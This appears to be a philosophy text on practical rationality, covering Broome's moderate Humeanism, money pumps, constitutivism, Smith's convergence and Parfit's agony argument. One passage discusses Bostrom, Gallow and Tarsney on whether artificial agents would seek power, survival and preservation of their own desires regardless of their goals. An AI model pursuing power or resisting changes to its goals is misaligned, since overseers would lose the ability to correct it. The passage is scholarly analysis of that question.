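In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome argues that the moderate Humean's position is unstable. His main example is Maurice, who is choosing between holidays. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to stay at home. (If he turns them down for Rome, he can think of himself as cultured.)

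Maurice's preferences are circular, but they seem sensible. Similar patterns are common. Amartya Sen describes a polite guest who chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes a small apple over a large one.

Maurice can escape the charge of inconsistency by describing his options more precisely. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely pleasant, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. If these are two outcomes, his ranking from best to worst is:

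1. home instead of Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home instead of the mountains

This ranking is transitive, but anyone can make their preferences transitive by distinguishing outcomes in this way. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A for no reason. They can say that "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different outcomes, and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. If we allow every such distinction, transitivity forbids no pattern of choices.

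Filipović describes Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. He looks as irrational as anyone could be, yet Maurice's method makes his preferences transitive too.

To stop this, we have to disallow some distinctions, and Broome considers two ways of doing so. We could say that outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both amount to saying that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean cannot say. An example is a preference for owning Fiat shares instead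 of Renault shares over owning Fiat shares instead of Volkswagen shares.

Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must accept either that reason permits any pattern of choices or that some individual preferences are contrary to reason: "She must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". If he is right, the many economists and philosophers who think that rationality is only consistency are relying on an absolute standard without noticing.

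### Can someone pump Maurice?

The money pump does not give a Humean a way to separate Maurice from people like Herb. Maurice will pay a dealer to swap a mountaineering trip for a trip to Rome, and pay again to stay at home instead. If the dealer then offers him the mountaineering trip, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he will pay a third time to go. He loses money even though his more precise ranking is transitive.

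Broome answers that this is unfair to Maurice. By offering him the mountains, the dealer turns the pleasant outcome Maurice has paid for into a cowardly one, and then charges him to get out of it. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the dealer uses no special knowledge or trickery, and that an argument meant to show the practical value of consistency ought to cover this kind of trading.

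Broome seems right about Maurice, since a sensible person can also lose money to a blackmailer. But his answer weakens the argument for transitivity, because anyone who cares about what they have turned down can give it. Filipović (2023) concludes in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* that a Humean who leaves people free to describe their options must either accept Broome's conclusion or stop using the money pump to justify the axioms.

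### Preferences that no one can act on

Transitivity still demands something of Maurice. He prefers "home instead of Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he should prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. But he can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available and he stays at home, he has chosen "home instead of mountaineering". Broome calls preferences *practical* if a person could act on them, and he concludes that a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences.

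James Dreier defended the moderate Humean in 1996 by arguing that non-practical preferences are real and that people can find out what theirs are. Maurice can imagine the choice without the cowardice and ask whether he would then rather stay at home than climb. His preferences are transitive if he would, and he is irrational if he wouldn't, so transitivity is not an empty requirement.

Preferences that no choice could reveal can still affect how people behave towards the offers themselves, so relying on them is less suspicious than it may seem. If Maurice really prefers staying at home without having refused the mountains, he has a motive to stop his friends from inviting him. Someone who invented the distinction only to escape criticism would not try to avoid the invitation.

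Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, but she need not prefer staying home when she could have gone to Rome over going to the mountains. Dreier could answer that she should divide Rome, not home, into two outcomes. Mamou anticipates an answer of this sort and complains that people would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before calling themselves rational, but that burden doesn't show that the test is wrong.

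Filipović raises a more serious objection, that Herb could easily have the imaginary preferences the test requires. He hates Fiat only when the alternative is Volkswagen, so he may well prefer a Fiat chosen over a Renault to a Volkswagen. He would then pass the test even though his choices look as circular as before.

If Herb wants only a high return, he has no ground for preferring Fiat shares when the alternative was Renault to Fiat shares when the alternative was Volkswagen, because the shares will earn the same either way. A moderate Humean can then criticise him for neglecting the connection between means and ends, which Broome counts among the constraints that moderate Humeans accept. If Herb also hates, for its own sake, owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen, he has a second, peculiar aim. But a Humean who can tolerate a preference for the destruction of the world should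 be able to tolerate this aim too.

### Who decides which differences count?

Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that Broome expects decision theory to do something it isn't meant to do. To apply the theory, we have to assume that the description of a choice includes everything the person cares about. Textbook problems about bets on coloured balls, for example, assume that the person cares about the money and not the colours. Given such a description, the person's preferences are either transitive or not.

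Maurice might describe his holidays as three outcomes or as four, but he cannot claim that both descriptions are complete. He is irrational if three outcomes capture everything he cares about, but not if it takes four. Mamou thinks that a separate theory should determine which description to use. On this view, moderate Humeanism concerns consistency within a description, so it neither allows nor forbids limits on how people redescribe their options. If Mamou is right, Broome is wrong to say that the moderate Humean must reject such limits.

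In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim gives a related reason to doubt that finer descriptions can always restore consistency. If the finer options are versions of the original ones, a coherent person's preferences over the two sets have to match. So Maurice can't coherently keep his circular ranking of the three holidays and add a transitive ranking of the four finer outcomes.

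Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou also discusses, shows why. In it, the value of staying at home is the average of the values of the different ways of staying at home, weighted by how likely each is if he stays. Suppose Maurice gives home instead of Rome a value of 10, Rome 6, mountaineering 4 and home instead of the mountains 1. If he thinks the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, "staying at home" has a value of 5.5. He therefore ranks Rome first, home second and mountaineering third, which is not circular. Maurice can reasonably say this, but he has to add that he never preferred mountaineering to staying at home as such, only to staying at home after turning the mountains down. Redescribing the options therefore replaces his circular preferences and does not excuse them.

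Mamou concedes that this defence does not show that the Humean view is safe when we choose a description. Someone still has to say what a good description is, and Filipović argues that every answer fails. If the person's own interests determine what counts as a good description, the requirement is too weak. People would use the same interests to distinguish outcomes and to rank them, so their distinctions and rankings would hardly ever conflict. Herb might say that Fiat will do worse than Volkswagen because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, and use that to justify counting the Fiat shares twice.

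If a standard outside the person's interests determines which differences between outcomes matter, we need a theory of that standard. Broome proposes that a difference matters if it makes an outcome better or worse. If staying at home really is cowardly when Maurice has turned down the mountains, it is a worse outcome than staying at home otherwise, and he is right to treat the two differently. Filipović thinks this standard soon becomes hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse, we seem to need to know first whether it is reasonable for him to mind it. And if the theory implies that he should ignore the feeling, it is unclear why he should follow the theory, since he would be giving up the option he likes better.

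Broome also holds that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic. Temkin (2014) challenges this claim in *Rethinking the Good* with what he calls spectrum arguments. A typical one begins with a short period of terrible pain. Slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long seems worse. If we repeat this step often enough, we reach a mild discomfort that lasts an enormously long time, and many people think this would be better than the terrible pain. One explanation is that the goodness of an outcome depends on what we compare it with. In that case, an appeal to goodness might not make everyone's preferences transitive either.

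Filipović proposes that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is not a universal requirement. Outcomes would be things that people can choose whatever else is on offer. Receiving $100 as a gift would still be different from stealing $100, but staying at home would be the same outcome whatever Maurice had turned down. His preferences would then be both circular and rational. Filipović suggests that Maurice could accept the first satisfactory holiday he is offered, and that different rules of choice may be rational in different circumstances, depending on how well they perform.

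This has a practical drawback when all three holidays are available at once. On Filipović's description, whichever one Maurice picks, he prefers another. On the finer description, staying at home would mean turning down the mountains, so it comes last, and he should go to Rome. That seems to be the right advice, and it comes from taking his worry about cowardice seriously. Filipović also still faces the question of what matters, because we can judge how well a rule performs only if we know what it is supposed to achieve.

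### Coherence relative to a goal

Kim's positive view suggests a better answer for the Humean. It starts from evidence that people often construct their preferences as they need them. In one experiment, most students preferred a job with a salary of $36,500 and 5 days' holiday to one with $31,500 and 15 days. But when researchers asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as attractive as the job with 15 days, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies the opposite preference.

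Decision theorists usually assume that all of a person's preferences should form one coherent whole. Kim argues that nobody could meet this demand, since it would require an opinion about every possible consequence, including owning a donkey in a blue hat. The minimal demand is that people's preferences be coherent within the decision they are making, relative to the goal they have adopted for it. By this standard, a man who favours seafood when he plans a holiday and steak when he plans lunch need not be making a mistake.

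A goal in this sense determines which consequences are relevant and how much each matters. Suppose a runner's goal is to finish a marathon as long as she suffers no permanent injury. She should prefer finishing in temporary pain to dropping out in good health, and dropping out in good health to finishing with permanent damage. If her goal were to finish no matter what, dropping out to avoid a little pain would be irrational. Within a single decision, this requirement is stricter than ordinary decision theory, which would allow her any consistent preferences about pain and finishing. Kim grants that it would be too weak as a complete account of rationality, and adds that people can also ask whether their choice of goals is coherent.

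In Broome's examples, Maurice's goals include not being a coward, so it is relevant that he has turned down the mountains. If Herb's goal is to earn the highest return, the shares he has turned down are irrelevant, and he cannot use them to divide one outcome into two. This lets us treat the two men differently without judging which goals are worth having.

Broome's argument therefore succeeds against Humeans who think that consistency alone can condemn a pattern of choices, but not against those who ask what the chooser cares about. They can disallow a distinction because it makes no difference to the chooser, without claiming that it would be irrational for anyone to care about it. Filipović is right that this makes transitivity a weak requirement, but people can still violate it. A student who reversed her preference between the two jobs has no distinction to appeal to if she doesn't care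 how the researchers put the question. But if she sincerely said that she wanted one job when choosing and the other when naming a salary, and that this difference mattered to her for its own sake, a moderate Humean would have to accept her preferences.

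## Is anything rational to do or want whatever one's goals are?

"Look after your health" is good advice for almost everyone, because most of what people want is easier to get if they are alive, healthy and free. Advice this general can seem to hold whatever people want, but it still depends on their having goals. Advice that needed no goals at all, if there is any, would hold even for someone to whom every outcome is equally good.

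Advice that helps with most goals is still relative, just as advice about happiness is hypothetical for Kant. A Humean can therefore give much advice without asking people what they want. If a woman sets fire to her savings, we can guess that she has made a mistake, since money would help with most things she might care about. But we are guessing about her goals, and she could show that we are wrong.

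### Rawls's primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined *primary goods* as things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. His list includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He needed such a list because he asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it or their own aims in life. Rawls thought that people who didn't know what they wanted most would try to secure primary goods.

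Rawls argued that although some people, such as monks who have taken a vow of poverty, don't want wealth, people who don't yet know their aims should still prefer a larger share, since they can refuse any wealth they turn out not to want. A monk can refuse money, but he still has to live in the society that the rules produce. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods, such as wealth and freedom, are less useful to people whose way of life depends on others sharing it. A monastery may struggle to survive in a society where everyone has the means and the freedom to do something else.

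Rawls later said that his list of primary goods depends partly on a moral conception of citizens as free and equal, not just on facts about human psychology. This makes the list more suitable for a theory of justice, but it also means the list is not simply a record of what rational people want.

### Why free information never hurts

Information is a better candidate for something that helps with any goal. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximise expected utility never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they choose. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should use more of our evidence rather than less when betting on a horse. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson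 published a closely related argument in 1931.

The operation for the patient discussed earlier has a 0.9 chance of curing her (utility 1) and a 0.1 chance of killing her (utility 0). Suppose a free and harmless scan would show for certain whether she would survive. Without the scan, she would have the operation, because its expected utility of 0.9 is higher than the 0.8 she gives to life with the illness. With the scan, she has a 0.9 chance of learning that the operation would cure her, in which case she has it, and a 0.1 chance of learning that it would kill her, in which case she refuses it. Her expected utility is now (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.98.

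The next table compares her with two other patients, and with the man who gives every outcome a utility of 5.

| Utility of life with the illness | Best choice without the scan | Expected utility without the scan | Expected utility with the scan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Operation | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | Refuse | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.045 |
| −0.5 (worse than death) | Operation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
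| 5 (like every other outcome) | Either | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first two patients disagree about the operation, but both should have the scan. The third gains nothing from the scan because she would choose the operation whatever it showed.

Good's proof generalises this reasoning. Let P(k) be the probability of getting result k, and let U(j, k) be the expected utility of act j given k. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one act for all the results, so the highest utility they can expect is the largest value, over all acts j, of the sum over k of P(k) × U(j, k). Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, so they can expect the sum over k of P(k) × the largest U(j, k). This second figure cannot be lower, because a person who has looked can still do what they would have done without looking. It is higher unless one act is best whatever the result.

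The theorem applies only to information that is "free", meaning that learning it has no drawback the person cares about. It therefore does not cover someone who would spoil a detective novel by reading the last page first, or someone who would rather not know whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease. The theorem also assumes that people respond sensibly to what they learn. A nervous investor who knows that bad news makes her panic may have good reason not to check the share price every hour.

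Within those limits, the theorem applies whether someone's goals are good or evil. But if he doesn't care what happens, both sums are 5, so he gains nothing by looking and the theorem gives him no reason to do so.

### Desires drawn at random

If information is useful for nearly every goal, survival and wealth may be too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a highly intelligent machine would probably seek survival, resources and better technology whatever its ultimate goals were. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this claim by imagining an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw does not favour any outcome over any other, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants another.

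Gallow proves that, given any two acts, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, is as likely to prefer the first as the second. For every set of desires that favours the first act, she is equally likely to get the opposite set, in which she dislikes whatever she would have liked. So she is as likely to prefer destroying herself as she is to prefer carrying on.

When Sia has more than two options, or a series of choices, her desires do make some choices likelier than others. Gallow finds three such biases:

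- **Leaving less to chance.** If an act could lead almost anywhere, its expected utility is an average of many outcomes that she likes and dislikes, so it tends to be middling. An act with a certain result is more likely to be her best option, and also more likely to be her worst.
- **Keeping choices open.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and waiting costs nothing. If the draw treats all ten prizes alike, today's has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.
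- **Keeping her desires.** If Sia changes her desires, her later choices will serve the new ones, and these may lead her to pick something she does not now want.

These biases are weaker than they sound. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, her bias towards keeping choices open makes her likely to play. Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few would give up the time it takes to become one.

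Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more favourable to the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney finds some truth in it, but we often cannot tell which of an agent's options would give it the most power until we know what it wants. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

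Human desires are not random. People need food and shelter, and most care about their families and their own futures, so Rawls's list suits them much better than it suits Sia. But it suits them because of what people are like and how they live.

### Gewirth's argument from action

An argument for absolute standards therefore needs something stronger than a goal that most people share. *Constitutivists* argue that certain aims or principles are part of what makes someone an agent, so anyone who acts is already committed to them. If constitutivists are right, absolute standards need not come from values that exist independently of agents, which is where Parfit thought they came from.

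Alan Gewirth gave an argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He asked what any agent must accept, speaking from their own point of view:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. I therefore regard my purpose as good, at least enough to pursue it.
3. I cannot pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, which includes life and health.
4. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so other people ought not to take them from me.
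6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent with purposes therefore has the same right.

If this works, even a murderer has to accept that his victims have rights, or else contradict himself.

The fifth step is the most contested. Gewirth defended it by arguing that anyone who denied having the right would have to accept that others may take away their freedom and well-being. That person would then accept that they may be left without something they must have, which contradicts the fourth step.

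But the "must" in the fourth step expresses only what I need for my purposes. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can hold only one of them. Each must have the plank to survive, but neither has to think that the other ought to let go. Each can accept that the other has just as much reason to hold on, and still fight for the plank. In the same way, I can insist on my freedom without making any claim about what others ought to do.

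Without the fifth step, the argument shows at most that every agent has grounds for protecting their own freedom and well-being. The ruler plotting to kill his rival can agree that the rival has grounds for hiring bodyguards and still see no reason to abandon the plot.

The third step also supports less than Gewirth needs. What people need depends on their purposes, and some purposes require very little. Gewirth observed that even someone who commits suicide has to be alive to do it. But that person needs life only until the act is complete, so it would be strange to conclude that they must value staying alive.

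### From willing an end to valuing humanity

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) concerns what people must value rather than what they need. A woman who wants to dance can ask whether her desire is a reason to dance. To answer, she needs some conception of herself that makes dancing worth doing, perhaps as a dancer or as someone who enjoys life. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*. The woman could give up any particular practical identity, but she must have at least one, because a person who reflects cannot act without taking something to be a reason.

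This need for reasons comes from being human, by which Korsgaard means being able to reflect on one's desires and decide whether to act on them. Korsgaard concludes that the woman's humanity is the source of all her reasons, so the woman must value her humanity if she values anything. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) builds the idea that people create their reasons into her definition of a reason, which is a ground for belief or action that the person has endorsed. She finds it suspicious that, on rival views, people need reasons in order to decide and just happen to find them in the world.

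Parfit would reject the starting point, since he thinks dancing is worth doing because of what it is like, not because anyone has endorsed it. But even if endorsement gives ends their value, it does not follow that the capacity to endorse is valuable. An illness can make a medicine valuable without being valuable itself. Korsgaard could answer that the woman relies on her own judgement whenever she endorses an end, and so must trust it. But she can trust her judgement without treating her humanity as something that everyone must respect.

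Korsgaard says that the argument shows at most that people must value their *own* humanity. To show that they must also value other people's, she argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially public. If you make a stranger see that you are in pain, he can't treat your words as mere noise, and she thinks he can't treat your reasons that way either. A Humean can reply that you can understand someone's reason without sharing it, as the sailor on the plank understands why the other sailor wants it.

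In her later work on freedom, Korsgaard also defends a more direct Kantian argument from action to morality. When people decide what to do, they cannot treat anything outside their own will as settling the question. But the will needs some principle to act on, and if no outside source can supply it, the only principle left is to act on principles that could be laws for all rational beings. This last step is the hardest to accept, because "I will always do what I most want" is also a principle, and a person can adopt it without anyone else imposing it. It is not obvious why a principle I give myself has to be one for everyone.

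### Could someone refuse to be an agent?

David Enoch objected in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that arguments like these would fail even if their claims about agency were correct. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Ferrero explains the objection by comparing agency with chess. Nobody can play chess without following its rules, but the rules give you no reason to move a bishop diagonally unless you have a reason to play. Enoch imagines someone who accepts that all agents have a certain aim but is content to be a *shmagent*, "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks that aim. If Korsgaard shows that agents must value humanity, the shmagent can ask what reason there is to be an agent.

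Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls within it, since playing chess and giving up chess are both things that agents do. Second, people cannot step outside agency to decide whether to take part in it. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one by looking for reasons and weighing them. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or killing themselves, but doing so deliberately requires agency.

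Enoch was not persuaded. In a reply quoted in *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019), he argued that inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is no better than inferring it from "you actually do this". Everyone inescapably grows older, but that gives nobody a reason to grow older. Enoch added that it doesn't matter whether a shmagent could coherently take part in the argument, because the shmagent is only a vivid way of raising a question that constitutivists have to answer.

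Leffler thinks constitutivists can concede the first point. They can use inescapability to show that nobody can opt out, and something else to explain why the standards have authority. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and argues that the nature of agency could give us reasons even if we had no reason to be agents. That seems possible, since a man may have had no reason to become a father and still have reasons to look after his child.

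So the shmagent does not refute constitutivism. Evan Tiffany raises a more serious difficulty, which is that the kind of agency people cannot escape may be too thin to support any interesting standards. To ask for reasons and act on the answers, you may have to take some means to some ends, but it is not obvious that you have to value humanity. Leffler objects that Tiffany begs the question by assuming that there is a thinner kind of agency. Constitutivists can reply that there is only one kind, and that it includes valuing humanity or whatever else they favour. Yet Leffler also argues that a sophisticated shmagent could have practical reasons while standing outside agency as constitutivists define it.

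The madman who wants a nuclear war, for example, deliberates, makes plans, and can explain why he is about to press the button. If he is an agent, people can be agents without valuing humanity. If he is not, he is a shmagent, and he can still do all of this without whatever he is missing. Constitutivists could say that he is committed to valuing humanity without realising it, but they would need an argument like Korsgaard's to show this. Ferrero's point that agency is inescapable is not enough.

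### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith tried another way to find standards that apply to everyone. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposed that something is desirable if all fully rational people would want it for its own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restates what being fully rational involves. Fully rational people have no false beliefs about means and ends and know all the relevant facts. Their desires fit together, are suitably general, and survive vividly imagining what it would be like to satisfy them.

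Smith saw that people could meet all these conditions and still want very different things. He therefore added that rational desires must not be arbitrary, and that this requires everyone who meets the other conditions to share them. If they would all want people to flourish, for example, then flourishing is desirable, and everyone has a reason to promote it, including people who don't care about it now.

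This proposal makes one claim about what "desirable" means and another that rational people would converge. Someone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second must conclude that nothing is desirable.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula makes the second claim hard to believe. This version of the Roman emperor wants only for other people to suffer. He knows all the facts about his victims, including exactly what they feel, and picturing their pain vividly makes him want it more. His desires are perfectly consistent, and his plans serve them well. Sharon Street has argued that coherent people could have even stranger aims.

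Caligula could be called arbitrary for wanting everyone except himself to suffer, but not if he wanted to suffer too. His desire would then be as general as a desire can be, and it would unify his other desires as well as benevolence unifies a saint's. There is no sign that more reasoning would bring him and the saint to agree.

Caligula is a bigger problem for Smith's proposal than for most theories. A desire-based theory implies that he has no reason to stop. But on Smith's proposal, something is desirable only if all rational people would converge on desiring it. If Caligula is fully rational, then other people's happiness is not desirable, and even the saint has no reason to promote it. If the convergence must hold among all *possible* rational people, this follows even if Caligula is merely possible.

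A defender of convergence can deny that Caligula is fully rational, perhaps by arguing that nobody could fully appreciate what pain is like and still want others to feel it. If "fully appreciate" means knowing exactly how the pain feels, a skilled torturer might do so better than most people. If it means responding with sympathy, Caligula doesn't fully appreciate pain, but only because the definition requires sympathy.

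Alex Worsnip has expressed a general worry about this kind of move. A theorist who keeps refining the ideal of a "coherent" and "informed" chooser until it excludes Caligula may be bringing in values without saying so. Because those words sound neutral, the ideal chooser's desires seem to show what reason itself recommends, when they may only reflect what the theorist had already decided was right. There is nothing wrong with holding that cruelty is bad, but someone who builds this into the definition of a rational person cannot then use rational people's desires as independent evidence for it.

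Smith now thinks that his earlier route "leads to a dead end". He still believes that some moral requirements apply to all agents, but he looks for them in the nature of agency. He argues that agents are beings who have and use the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it. Caligula seems to have both capacities in full, so Smith has to explain how they could require him to care about anyone else.

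An opponent of Caligula could also stop looking for a fault in his reasoning. Parfit would say that the suffering of Caligula's victims itself gives him a reason not to want it, and that he fails to respond to that reason even if his desires are fully consistent.

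## Can an informed and consistent desire still be irrational?

Caligula is an awkward test of Parfit's view because people who condemn him may be calling him cruel rather than irrational. Parfit's favourite examples instead concern people's attitudes to their own pain. Sobel (2011) explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that these examples have an advantage because many defenders of desire-based theories accept that someone might have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid their own agony.

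### Tuesdays, radios and future agony

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, because the man has a strong reason not to prefer a much more painful ordeal, and its falling on a Tuesday gives him no reason to prefer it.

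Parfit does not think every desire can be criticized in this way. If some people like a sensation that others hate, nobody is making a mistake. But people can have reasons to prefer one future experience to another. He reserves "irrational", like "wicked", for extreme cases. Someone who would rather have an hour of agony tomorrow than an hour of mild pain now is irrational, but less so than the Tuesday man, because people arguably have some reason to care less about what is further away.

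A desire can also be useful without being rational. If Parfit knew that someone would torture him tomorrow, wanting it to happen might make him happier today. He would then have a reason to make himself want it, but he thinks the desire itself would still be irrational.

Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees raises a different problem. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good in having a radio on. His disposition seems to give him no reason to turn on radios, but it doesn't make him irrational, any more than a nervous tic would. Hubin replies that valuing something takes more than a disposition to act, but this doesn't help Humeans with the Tuesday man, who has a settled preference and plans his life around it.

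In a third kind of case, the person lacks a desire we would expect them to have. Parfit imagines a smoker who doesn't care about her later life and would not come to care however carefully she thought about it. If she gets lung cancer, it will frustrate many strong desires that she will have then but doesn't have now.

### The agony argument

Parfit turned cases like the smoker's into an argument against desire-based theories in *On What Matters* (2011). Its steps are:

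1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid their own future agony.
2. On desire-based theories, all of a person's reasons come from what the person wants now, or would now want after learning the relevant facts and deliberating well.
3. Someone could know the facts, deliberate well, and still have no desire that avoiding future agony would serve.
4. Desire-based theories therefore imply that this person has no reason to avoid it.
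5. So desire-based theories are false.

One objection to the third step is that nobody can be in agony without wanting it to stop. Parfit agrees, but points out that a person may not have this desire until the agony begins. Sobel quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that imprudent people's future pain is "foreseen but not fore felt". A vivid impression of the pain would make most of them care about it, but Sidgwick doubted that it would make everyone care, and Sobel accepts this.

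Humeans therefore have to reject the first step or the second. Sharon Street rejects the first. She holds that future agony gives people a reason to avoid it now only if avoiding it would serve a desire they already have. Sobel rejects the second step.

### Is the Tuesday man mistaken or only strange?

Street argued in 2009 that the Tuesday man seems irrational only because we have not imagined him in enough detail. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses two ways Street fills in his psychology.

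Perhaps the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesdays he minds pain as much as anyone and bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. From Wednesday to Monday he plots against his Tuesday self, who tries to undo his plans. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. We may then be objecting to how he treats this other person rather than to an irrational preference.

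Alternatively, he may stay indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, enduring it as calmly as a Buddhist monk might endure hot coals. Some odd evolutionary history might have given him this weekly cycle. Since he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to have his operations then.

Chappell replies that the calm man is the wrong example. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. So he may be responding to a difference in what the pain is like, not to the day. Chappell instead imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preference is about Tuesdays as such. If this man mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as on any other day.

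Chappell distinguishes the two men by offering them a choice. A machine will either make them suffer intensely on Tuesday while convincing them that it is Wednesday, or make them suffer moderately on Wednesday. If the calm man sensibly chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. A man who is truly indifferent to it will choose Tuesday, and he seems no less irrational than before.

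Chappell has restored Parfit's example, but Street could still say that this man is strange but not mistaken. A Humean who wants to call him irrational must find a fault in how his desires fit together. Michael Smith suggests that the man's distinction between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary, which makes his desires less unified. Parfit answers, in a passage that Sobel quotes, that a preference is arbitrary only when no fact gives us a reason to have it. Most people think it is arbitrary to mind an ordeal less because it is on a Tuesday, but not because it is less painful. Parfit thinks we can explain this only by saying that painfulness gives us a reason and the day of the week does not, which desire-based theories deny. Moderate Humeans had the same trouble with Maurice's holidays, because that case also required someone to say which differences between outcomes matter.

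### Do future dislikes count now?

Sobel agrees with Parfit that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, but denies that a desire-based theory is limited to present desires. His defence begins with pain that a person is feeling now. On Parfit's account, being in pain is bad because one dislikes the sensation, and nobody has a reason to dislike it. Sobel finds this surprisingly close to the Humean view, because it allows an attitude that people have no reason to hold to give them reasons.

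It also weakens Parfit's complaint that desire-based theories are "built on sand" because they trace every reason to a desire that the person has no reason to have. Parfit points out that Hume, at the end of the passage about exercise and health, writes that something must be "desirable on its own account", though Hume's theory entitled him only to say "desired". But if a dislike that people have no reason to have can still give them reasons, Parfit needs to explain why a desire cannot.

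Parfit's explanation is that dislikes are not desires. People can want to avoid a future pain, but they can dislike only a pain they are feeling. Sobel replies that this might make dislikes a special kind of desire. Even if they are not desires, they are still attitudes for or against something, and he thinks the real dispute is whether all reasons come from such attitudes. Dislikes are also unusually well informed, since someone who dislikes a sensation knows exactly what it is like.

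Sobel proposes the *Reasons Transfer Principle* to connect future dislikes with present reasons: if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help themselves get it. The smoker therefore has a reason to stop smoking, and Chappell's Tuesday man has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, because he will hate it when it comes.

The principle applies to people whatever they want now, so it looks like an absolute standard. Sobel compares it with the principle of taking the means to one's ends, because it gives no guidance until the person cares about something at some time, and it then serves whatever that is. By contrast, a requirement to help strangers might serve nothing the person ever cares about. If Parfit still refuses to call the theory desire-based, Sobel is willing to give up the label.

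Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, defends a desire-based theory but finds Sobel's argument circular, because the principle serves the smoker's concerns only if her future concerns already count today, which is the point in dispute. The fact that these concerns will be hers is not enough to make them count today, just as she need not celebrate today a birthday she will have in ten years.

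Shemmer also objects that the principle is too demanding. Suppose a scholar foresees that he will lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. He doesn't disapprove of that life, but it doesn't attract him now. Sobel's principle seems to imply that he has a reason to start helping his future self get rich. This is harder to accept than the claim that the smoker should avoid agony, though the principle treats both cases alike. Perhaps the smoker's case convinces us because agony is bad, as Parfit thinks, and not because of a general rule about future desires.

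On Shemmer's own theory, all reasons come from present desires, but people should often treat future reasons as if they had authority now. In his example, Ilya, a 20-year-old planning a road trip, knows that his friends will urge him to drive too fast. Under that pressure, he will underestimate how much he cares about his future safety. He therefore has a reason to adopt a policy of giving great weight to future harm, and to make that policy hard to overturn, as a constitution protects certain laws from a simple majority.

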